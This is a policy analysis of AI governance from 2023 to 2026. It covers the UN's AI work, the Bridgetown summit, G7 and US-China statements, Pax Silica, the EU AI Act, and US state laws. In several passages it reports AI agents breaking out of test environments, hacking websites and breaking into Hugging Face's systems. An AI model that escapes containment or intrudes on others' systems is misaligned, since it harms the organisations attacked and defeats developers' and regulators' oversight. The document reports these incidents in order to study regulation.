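On 24 September 2025, the day before the Global Dialogue formally launched, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control and global governance of AI. The General Assembly had adopted its resolution without a vote less than a month earlier, but this was weak evidence of American support because it only means that no country insisted on a vote.

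Read strictly, Kratsios' objection to centralised control does not apply to a panel that cannot prescribe policy or a meeting that cannot negotiate. American officials still take part in some of this work. Katie Strickland, an adviser in Kratsios' office, spoke at the Geneva session about adoption and economic growth, and the American institute belongs to the testing network. But Kratsios also rejected "global governance", so the United States seems unlikely to accept the next step, in which governments would turn the panel's findings into common obligations.

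The absence of the United States matters more than that of most other countries would, because American companies develop many of the leading models. China is also an obstacle. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes, and China is promoting a separate organisation for AI cooperation. An agreement without either country could help others test the models they buy, but it could not require the main developers to submit to inspection.

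### Guterres's call at Bridgetown

The UN and Barbados co-hosted the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety on 23 November 2026. In the interview *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, Gill told Goldberg that concern had risen after AI models hacked into websites and took actions that people had not intended. Gill also said that 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly in September, up from about 50 a year earlier.

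The organisers did not intend to negotiate rules. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that the summit's closing text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, calls for governments, companies and foundations to invest more in poorer countries' AI capacity. Participants also proposed that countries share regional pools of AI chips. Guterres has suggested a capacity-building fund with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that the closing text names no donors.

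Guterres made his more ambitious request in two versions. In his speech, he asked governments "to develop within the next year" a globally inclusive framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At his closing press conference, he asked them only "to begin discussions" on one, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Governments could meet the second request by putting the subject on the agenda in New York in May 2027, whereas the first requires a finished framework by about 23 November 2027.

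Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists what the framework should contain. A reasonable test of the stronger version would be whether governments had agreed on a text, open to every UN member, with all six parts:

| Part of the framework | What would show that governments had delivered it |
|---|---|
| Shared safety measures | A list of measures that participating governments accept |
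| Common approaches to testing | Methods that let one country use or compare another's results |
| Clear safeguards and standards | Requirements specific enough for an outsider to check |
| Basic transparency | A minimum that developers must disclose, including about serious incidents |
| Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models | Named evaluators whom the developers do not control, with enough access to do the work |
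| Support for every country to apply the framework | Money or staff that someone has actually committed |

The right-hand column is an interpretation, because Guterres did not set criteria. He also did not ask for a treaty. Gill told Goldberg that the approach would not mean uniform global regulation, and countries could make different choices while sharing features such as comparable evaluations and lessons from near misses. Governments could therefore fully satisfy the call with another voluntary commitment, though one much more precise than the Bletchley Declaration.

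Independent oversight will probably be the hardest part. The testing network already works on common methods, and governments can share information about incidents without giving up much authority. But an independent evaluator would need access to advanced models, which requires cooperation from the countries where companies train them. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. If governments adopted the other five parts but left oversight to the companies, they would not have done what Guterres asked in his speech.

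Guterres is about to leave office, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that Guterres plans to advise his successor to pay particular attention to control of AI. Gill named three meetings in 2027 at which governments could act: the Global Dialogue in May, an AI summit in Switzerland in June, and the G20 summit of large economies in Manchester in December. The G20 meets after the one-year deadline, and most UN members do not belong to it.

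## Which countries an agreement must include to count as global

The framework that Guterres requested at Bridgetown would be open to every UN member. But an agreement with many members can still miss most frontier AI, while one between just the United States and China can cover most of it. Benaich did not specify in his forecast which kind of agreement would count as global.

### Counting states and counting computing power

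The simpler test is to count the states that have accepted an agreement. The UN has 193 members, so a natural threshold is a majority, or 97. The Bletchley Declaration had 28 countries, about 15% of the UN's membership.

Alternatively, an agreement can be judged by its coverage, meaning how much frontier AI development takes place under the governments that have agreed. Nobody measures this directly, but computing power is a reasonable substitute because developers need enormous amounts of it to train frontier models. The UN's scientific panel cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to UN News (2026). The panel adds that companies from these two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models.

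An agreement without the United States can cover at most about 25% of the computing power, and one without China at most about 85%. An agreement between only these two countries would cover about 90%, although they make up just 1% of UN members. If the other 191 members signed an agreement without them, it would cover about 10%.

The percentages are older than the panel's July 2026 report suggests. They probably come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, which gives the same split. The research group Epoch AI dates that split to May 2025. The study also found that the performance of AI supercomputers had doubled every nine months. If the world's total has grown at that rate since May 2025, it is now more than four times as large, and the estimate omits most of today's computing power. The shares may have shifted, but a third country would have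 had to build extremely fast to change the conclusion.

The figures also show where the machines are, but their users may be in other countries. Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centres abroad, and the US Commerce Department took steps to restrict this in November 2026. Coverage is therefore a rough measure, which can distinguish 10% from 90% but not 75% from 80%.

The better test depends on what an agreement is for. If governments want to limit how companies train and test frontier models, they need the countries where that work happens. If they want to limit how police forces or welfare offices use AI, the number of countries matters more, because almost any government can buy a model that someone else trained. Including more countries also gives an agreement more legitimacy, particularly among those that will be affected by the technology but did not help build it.

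An agreement can pass both tests regardless of what its parties promised. The UN General Assembly's August 2025 resolution creating the panel and the Global Dialogue passes both because all 193 members adopted it by consensus, but it contains no requirements or requests for developers.

### Paris and New Delhi

France hosted the summit after Seoul, on 10 and 11 February 2025. The closing statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Climate Action counts 61 countries, perhaps because a few joined late. All of the 58 except the Vatican are UN members, so 30% of UN members supported the statement, twice the share at Bletchley.

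China, India and Brazil signed, but the United States and Britain declined. The Canadian list includes 22 of the 28 countries that had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. The other six are the United States, Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. Coverage therefore fell from at least 90% to at most 25%, even though the number of states doubled.

The signatories named six priorities, including wider access to AI, less market concentration and environmental sustainability. They also announced projects, including a platform for public-interest AI and an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency.

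The Paris statement was a step back on safety. According to TVC News, governments and companies had agreed in Seoul that the Paris summit would define risk thresholds requiring international action. The statement contains no thresholds. It commends the two earlier summits and notes the voluntary commitments made there. Anthropic called the summit a "missed opportunity".

A spokesperson for Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, said the declaration lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not properly address national security. Governments usually make a text vaguer to attract signatures, but on this account France lost Britain's signature partly because the text was too vague. The explanation may leave out the influence of the United States, Britain's closest ally, which had also refused to sign.

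The statement set no deadlines for its priorities. For follow-up, it listed meetings organized by others, including a summit in Kigali and China's annual AI conference. The signatories also reaffirmed that they would start the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel, which the General Assembly did six months later. Starting them was a real result, but governments had already promised to do so in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement.

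At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, this time including the United States as well as China. The declaration relied on voluntary initiatives, so the wider support created no new obligations.

### The G7 at Évian

The G7 consists of the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada. They make up 4% of UN members, but because the United States is among them, their agreements cover at least 75% of the computing power.

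At their summit in Évian from 15 to 17 June 2026, the leaders had lunch with executives from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral. Newsday (2026) reports that President Macron urged the rich democracies to regulate advanced AI together. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up guardrails, and that technology companies should not be left in charge of safety.

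The leaders adopted nine declarations. According to Tanner and colleagues, the one on children contained the clearest commitments on AI. In it, the leaders called for AI systems that suit the user's age, such as chatbots that adapt their language for children, and for coordinated action against AI-generated sexual abuse material. They also favoured compatible rules across advanced economies over separate national ones. The leaders discussed sharing information about AI incidents, but their texts did not mention the Hiroshima process, which had produced the G7's own code of conduct for developers.

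The result may have been modest partly because the Trump administration had barred all foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models three days before the summit began. The ban applied to citizens of the other six G7 countries and overshadowed the discussion of AI. Évian suggests that meeting the coverage test does not ensure strong commitments on frontier risks. A group with most of the world's AI computing power met the heads of the main developers, but its firmest AI commitments were on another subject.

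### Two calls without the United States or China

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, a declaration supporting compulsory testing. None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed it. Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, counts 20 signatory countries. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counts 22 leaders, including the president of the European Commission.

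The leaders' most ambitious idea was a new international institution. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes them asking UN members to "explore creating" a body that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Verification would go further than anything in the Bletchley or Seoul texts. But the leaders did not define the thresholds, design the body or set a date for a decision.

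The 20 countries make up about 10% of UN members and together have less than 10% of the computing power. They include Germany, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, so support for the call is fairly diverse, but hardly any frontier developers would have to answer to these governments. In the same week, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI.

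France, which had not signed, produced its own text seven weeks later. Macron brought together about 50 participants on 9 November, mostly by video, to continue the contacts from Évian. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), which cites the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the signatories:

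- Countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway.
- Companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.
- Civil society groups: AI Safety Connect, Ifri, LawZero and SaferAI.

Five of the six countries had already signed the September call, so France was the only new signatory. Several governments took part in the meeting without signing. dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken* lists the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among the participants, but no official EU representative. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan among the endorsers, but the Canadian and French governments' lists do not. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, did support more exchange between countries on assessing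 risks, while stressing that states could monitor models in different ways.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the promises. All signatories are to develop a common framework for evaluating advanced models, building on the international network of AI safety institutes. The evaluations would focus on cyberattacks, loss of control, and nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks. Signatories would publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository. They would also strengthen early warnings and reporting of serious incidents, and study whether to create a special mechanism for international cooperation.

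Developers also promised to inform the public about their models' abilities, limits and known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, create ways to interrupt a model's operation, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments plan to open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

Some of this repeats the White House and Seoul pledges, but the repository would be new, and useful because standard formats would let outsiders compare companies' test results directly. The promise on incidents is also concrete for two of its signatories, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems four months before both companies signed it.

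The French presidency's announcement of the Paris Call includes no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre on law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the call's contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. The results of earlier pledges mostly support him, although the Seoul deadline shows that a date alone can have some effect. The call's most likely follow-up is in the G20, where the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to put AI near the top of the agenda in 2027.

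The Paris Call covers less than 10% of the computing power if only governments are counted. Counting by company would raise that share considerably, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, though no public estimate gives each developer's share. These companies are American, and none of the six governments could inspect their models on its own authority. Large gaps would also remain. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not sign, and xAI and the Chinese developers are also absent. A company's signature is also worth less than its government's, because a government could pass a law that applied to the company's competitors too.

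### What the United States and China wrote down

The United States and China, both absent from the two calls, negotiated with each other in 2026. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits the visit with making the discussion of AI more pragmatic. Fudan is a Chinese public university, so this is a rather favourable reading, but more specific agreements followed.

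The first came from a three-day summit in Washington in September. On 26 September both governments announced in writing that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces. The channel is also meant for discussing risks and benefits. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, adds that they scheduled a dialogue on AI for November.

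The Chinese and US governments both reported the agreement to set up an AI safety channel, which makes it the best-documented AI agreement between the two countries in 2026. Their accounts differ in emphasis. China's foreign ministry said in a one-page statement with few details that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on preventing crises. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

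Such a channel could help if, for example, an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital network in the other and officials had to decide quickly whether it was an attack. Its value depends on details missing from press accounts of the statements, such as what counts as an incident, how soon a government must report one and who answers the call. The channel does not limit how either country builds or uses AI. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make the relationship's stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy.

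After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November, Trump told reporters in Washington on 20 November that the two had agreed "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR story, reported no further details about what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Trump was describing an intention to agree on something later.

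Bessent gave a more specific account in a CNBC interview the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He described the understanding broadly, saying humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also more narrowly, saying nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved.

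The two versions differ greatly. A drone that chooses its own target in the middle of a battle would violate the broader version, but probably not the narrower one if a general had ordered the battle. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", the standard the two countries set in 2024 for decisions to use nuclear weapons. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets without reading it is arguably involved but not in control.

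Both November accounts come from spoken remarks by American officials. Neither news story quotes a written text or a Chinese official on these points, and neither mentions the AI dialogue that the two governments had scheduled for that month. The accounts may still be accurate, since Trump and Bessent had little reason to invent an agreement that China could deny. But outsiders cannot check whether either government is complying with an understanding they know only from two different American summaries. The understanding also did not lead the United States to accept binding rules at the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which ended in Geneva a day later.

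An agreement between these two countries would cover about 90% of the computing power for frontier models. That figure is much less relevant to military AI, because armed drones can run on small, cheap models. Russia, Ukraine and Israel matter a great deal on the battlefield but account for very little of the computing power in the supercomputer estimates.

### The Shanghai organisation and Pax Silica

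Both governments are also recruiting other countries into their own groupings. China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at a summit of Pacific economies later that year. A year after Li's proposal, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the organisation at China's annual AI conference in Shanghai. Its headquarters are tentatively planned for the same city. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for countries to cooperate on innovation. Tanner and colleagues see it as part of an attempt to build alternative institutions for AI governance.

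States normally create international organisations by treaty, and this agreement is probably one. If so, it may be a more formal legal commitment than any of the declarations since Paris. But signature is usually only the first step, as the Council of Europe's convention shows. In August, Tanner and colleagues reported signatures rather than ratifications and still called the organisation "proposed", so the agreement was probably not yet in force. Once it is, its members' main duties will probably concern the organisation itself, such as its budget and voting rules. Nothing in Chinese officials' description of the organisation suggests limits on what AI developers may do.

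The 29 signatories are 15% of UN members, about the same share as at Bletchley. The organisation would cover 15% to 25% of the computing power with China but without the United States. It could still appeal to many governments, since governments ranked help with building AI capacity first in the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue.

Pax Silica, the American grouping, has a different purpose, which is to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI equipment and rare earths. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with an explicitly non-binding declaration. At its second summit, on 25 and 26 June 2026, it gained ten partners: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, the EU, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands and Panama. It now has 24 signatories, and Taiwan supports the principles through a separate statement.

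The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement at that summit in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. The State Department has put some money into Pax Silica, and expects to make three awards of between $1 million and $50 million for a system that would verify the origin of chips and minerals and speed up their shipment. The system will begin with a trial at Panama's ports. This is a more concrete follow-up than most of the safety declarations have had, even though the Pax Silica text has no legal force.

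Pax Silica covers at least 75% of the computing power because it includes the United States. It also shows a weakness in that measure, which gives almost no weight to the Netherlands and Taiwan even though the most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. An agreement to restrict who can train frontier models might need these two more than it needs most countries with large data centres. But Pax Silica's members have not agreed to any such restriction. They want chips to reach trusted partners reliably, which would tend to increase AI development among those partners.

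The two groupings compete more over influence than over rules. Joining one does not seem to prevent a country from supporting stricter oversight elsewhere. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June and signed the call for control of frontier models in September.

### Each agreement under both tests

In the table, the lower coverage figure is the American share, the Chinese share or both combined, and the upper figure adds the full 10% that belongs to other countries. The state counts leave out the EU, the African Union Commission and the Vatican. None of these texts covers a majority of UN members. Five cover more than half of the computing power, or six with the Bletchley Declaration, in every case because the United States took part.

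| Agreement | States (share of UN members) | Computing power covered | Main promise | Deadline or follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 (15%) | 90–100% | Identify shared risks and study them | A further summit in 2024 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 57 (30%) | 15–25% | Six broad priorities, including access and sustainability | No deadline; a list of other meetings |
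| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | More than 80 (over 40%) | 90–100% | Voluntary initiatives | A summit in Switzerland in June 2027 |
| G7 declaration on children online, Évian, June 2026 | 7 (4%) | 75–85% | AI systems that suit the user's age, and action against abuse material | No deadline reported |
| Pax Silica declaration, December 2025, as of June 2026 | About 23 (12%) | 75–85% | Cooperate on supplies of chips, AI equipment and minerals | Funding and a trial in Panama |
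| Agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization, July 2026 | 29 (15%) | 15–25% without the United States | Establish the organisation | Probably ratification, then a headquarters in Shanghai |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September 2026 | 20 (10%) | Under 10% | Support compulsory testing and explore a new institution | No deadline; open to more signatures |
| US-China statements, September 2026 | 2 (1%) | 90% | Set up a channel for AI incidents | An AI dialogue planned for November 2026 |
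| Paris Call, November 2026 | 6 (3%) | Under 10% by governments; more if companies count | Common evaluations, a public repository and incident warnings | No deadline; open to more signatures |
| US-China understandings, November 2026, known from American officials' remarks | 2 (1%) | 90%, though this means little for military AI | Joint guardrails, and human involvement in major military operations | None announced |

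## National and regional laws that bind AI companies abroad

The European Union's AI Act forces companies to test AI models and report accidents, which no agreement between governments yet does. The act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Benaich and Chalmers treated it as regional law and left it out when they graded progress on global governance. Leaving it out makes sense if global governance means agreements between countries, but less sense if a European law changes how American companies build models for everyone.

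### What the AI Act requires of model developers

A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, like the models behind ChatGPT. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a rule of thumb that a model usually counts if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate language, images or video. The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Putting a model on the market includes selling access over the internet, letting people download it or building it into an app. Internal use can also count if the company needs it to provide a service to others.

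Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which in practice are mostly frontier models. According to the European Commission's online edition of the act's *Article 51*, the law presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That is a tenth of the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of learning that one will. It can argue that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the heavier duties apply until the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is just as capable or has a similar impact.

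| Duty | Who has it | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | All providers, with an exception for open models | Records of training, data, computing power, energy use and test results, which regulators can request |
| Information for other developers | All providers, with the same exception | An account of what the model can and cannot do, for companies that build products on it |
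| EU representative | Providers based outside the EU, with the same exception | A contact in the EU, appointed before the model goes on sale |
| Copyright policy | All providers | Ways to identify and respect rights holders' refusals to let their work be used |
| Training summary | All providers | A public summary of the content used for training |
| Evaluation | Providers of models with systemic risk | Standardised tests, including documented red-teaming |
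| Risk management | Providers of models with systemic risk | Assessing and reducing risks that come from developing, selling or using the model |
| Incident reports | Providers of models with systemic risk | Telling the Commission's AI Office about serious incidents "without undue delay" |
| Security | Providers of models with systemic risk | Protecting the model and its physical infrastructure |

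According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, the exception for open models requires public access to the model's weights and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The exception does not apply to models with systemic risk.

Several of these duties cover the same subjects as the White House pledges of 2023, but the AI Office can privately request documents that companies never published. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code, and its powers are among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

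The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a company for withholding documents, giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. It must hear the company before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

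The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026. For models already on the market before the duties began, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### A voluntary route to a compulsory result

The act's requirements are broad, so independent experts wrote a code of practice that explains how companies can meet them. The code was published on 10 July 2025 and has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that declines must still meet the act's requirements and convince the Commission that it does so some other way. The Seoul commitments, by contrast, placed no duties on companies that did not join.

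The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta did not sign (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026), and DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

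During the first year, the AI Office treated companies that had signed the code but not yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith, and the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. But signing does not create a legal presumption that a company complies with the act. EU lawmakers confirmed this in 2026 when they removed the Commission's power to approve such codes through a formal legal act, on the grounds that the codes have limited legal effect.

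### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of questions dealt with security, outside testing and how companies monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a training summary and had not taken part in informal talks with the office. The duty to publish that summary is one of the easiest parts of the act to check, but many companies were evidently still ignoring it a year after it began.

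In accidents over the summer, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations. The Commission asked both companies about these incidents in October and sent further questions on 6 November. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the companies had reported incidents as the act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. This limits how much the Commission can learn from mandatory reports.

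Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. Some earlier headlines had called the Commission's October questions an investigation, but a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

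It is unclear whether the act covers a model that a company is still testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some legal experts think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggested another theory, that the escapes could show a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies could challenge either reading in court, and if they won, the act would not cover the kind of accident that put frontier models on front pages in 2026.

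The Commission may also lack the staff to use its powers fully. The unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In an open letter, three campaign groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, complain that the most demanding duties depend on what companies report about themselves. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Reviewers found the same weakness in the voluntary pledges, although a company that lies to the AI Office risks a fine.

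### The high-risk rules, 16 months late

The act also has rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses borrowers. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It also moved the date for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

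Lawmakers gave practical reasons for the delay. The technical standards for compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that were supposed to supervise companies. The new law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline, so companies that had prepared on time gained little from it.

The law was partly a retreat, but it also bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. That ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The law did not change the dates for general-purpose models, so OpenAI and Google have had to comply since August 2025, while an employer's hiring software has until the end of 2027.

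### California, New York, South Korea and China

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since 1 January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
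| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much the same companies as in California | Similar, but with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since 22 January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines | Companies serving Korean users, including foreign ones | Label AI output, manage the risks of models above 10^26 operations, appoint a local representative if large and foreign | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
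| China's measures on generative AI | In force since 15 August 2023, with separate labelling rules since 1 September 2025 | Services for the public in mainland China | Control content and, for services that can influence public opinion, pass a security assessment and register the algorithm | Depends on other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data |

California comes closest to making the Seoul commitments compulsory. Its law requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, as they promised to do in Seoul, and to follow it. The companies still choose their own thresholds, so the requirement is binding but not very precise. The fines are small for companies of this size, and the law probably works more through publicity and the threat of a lawsuit by the state's attorney general.

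The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws such as California's. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order in which he told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to draft a federal law to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so overriding California's act would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. Uuk cites a Financial Times report that Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres. Their win probably makes it harder to pass a federal law that cancels state rules without replacing them.

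China regulated generative AI before the EU did, but it has no general AI law. Its government put a draft on the legislative agenda in 2023 and has since relied on narrower measures. South Korea has a general law that resembles the EU's in some ways, but its highest fine would be trivial for a frontier developer.

### The argument that one jurisdiction's law can govern everyone

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread through companies rather than treaties. Applied to frontier AI, the argument has three premises:

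1. Most frontier developers sell in the markets that have these laws.
2. They follow one practice worldwide, because keeping several would cost too much.
3. Global governance exists to produce a common practice, so it does not matter whether a treaty or a large market produced it.

If all three are true, a law passed in Brussels or Sacramento counts as global progress.

The first premise is mostly true of the EU. Most of the leading American developers have signed the code, and they would have little reason to sign if they did not plan to sell in the EU. Chinese developers reach Europe largely through models that anyone can download. The act covers those models too, but the Commission might struggle to collect a fine from a company with no staff or property in Europe. The premise is false for China's rules, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China.

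California does not depend on this premise as much. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters in the state, so its law applies to them directly. In terms of coverage, California may therefore matter more than most of the summit declarations, which had dozens of signatories but no power over these companies.

A more serious problem is that the act covers the products a company sells in Europe, but not necessarily everything it builds. If the Commission is right that the rules don't apply during testing, a company can develop a dangerous model for months before it has any duties specific to that model, as long as the model doesn't escape or support a service. Companies must notify the Commission about a model that will cross the threshold, which gives regulators some warning but doesn't let them approve or stop the training.

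### Which duties cross borders

Whether a company follows one practice worldwide depends on what the law requires. Training a frontier model is so expensive that companies normally train one and sell it everywhere. They test that model before release and protect a single set of weights, so if the AI Act makes a company do either better, users in Brazil and Kenya benefit as much as users in France. The training summaries are public, so people outside the EU can read them too.

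Companies can more easily limit their compliance with other duties to Europe. Technical documents and incident reports go to the AI Office, and a regulator in Nairobi has no right to see them. A chatbot can tell European users that it is a machine and leave the notice out elsewhere.

Companies can also comply with a region's laws by withholding products there. In 2024 Meta withheld its new Llama models that could process images from the EU, and its licence did not allow European companies and residents to use them directly. Apple kept its AI features off European iPhones until spring 2025. Neither case is good evidence about the AI Act, because Meta's conflict with regulators was mainly over its use of Europeans' posts as training data, and Apple blamed the EU's competition rules for digital platforms. But both cases show that a company with one global product can still leave out a region,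 in which case the law changes only what is available to Europeans.

The American export-control order of June 2026 supports the second premise better, because Anthropic could exclude foreigners only by switching off two models for everyone. However, few people would call the order a good example of global governance.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for the second premise. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot control what others do with their copies. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, which is more than 3 × 10^24 operations for a model trained with 10^25. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the person who does it would normally have no duties as a provider, in Europe or anywhere else. People may therefore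 end up using a version without safeguards even if the original developer complies fully.

There is also little direct evidence so far that the AI Act has changed how companies test or secure models. The safety frameworks of 2025 could be a result of the Act, the Seoul deadline, or both. Separating the two effects would require information about what companies did internally. The AI Office may now have that information, but outsiders don't.

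### Whether a common practice is enough

The third premise is the weakest. Governments also negotiate with one another to limit what they do themselves, to share information and to give affected countries a say. The AI Act does little of this outside the EU. It excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and it puts no duty on any foreign government. European voters can change the Act through elections, but people in other countries have no vote on it even when it affects them.

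China's rules show why a shared practice may not be progress. Chinese developers train their models to satisfy official limits on content and then publish the weights. Even on computers outside China, DeepSeek's models have avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre or repeated the official line. Chinese law is thus changing what an AI product does worldwide, much as the Brussels effect predicts. If the AI Act counts as global governance because it spreads, excluding China's rules requires a further reason, and the obvious one is that other countries never agreed to them.

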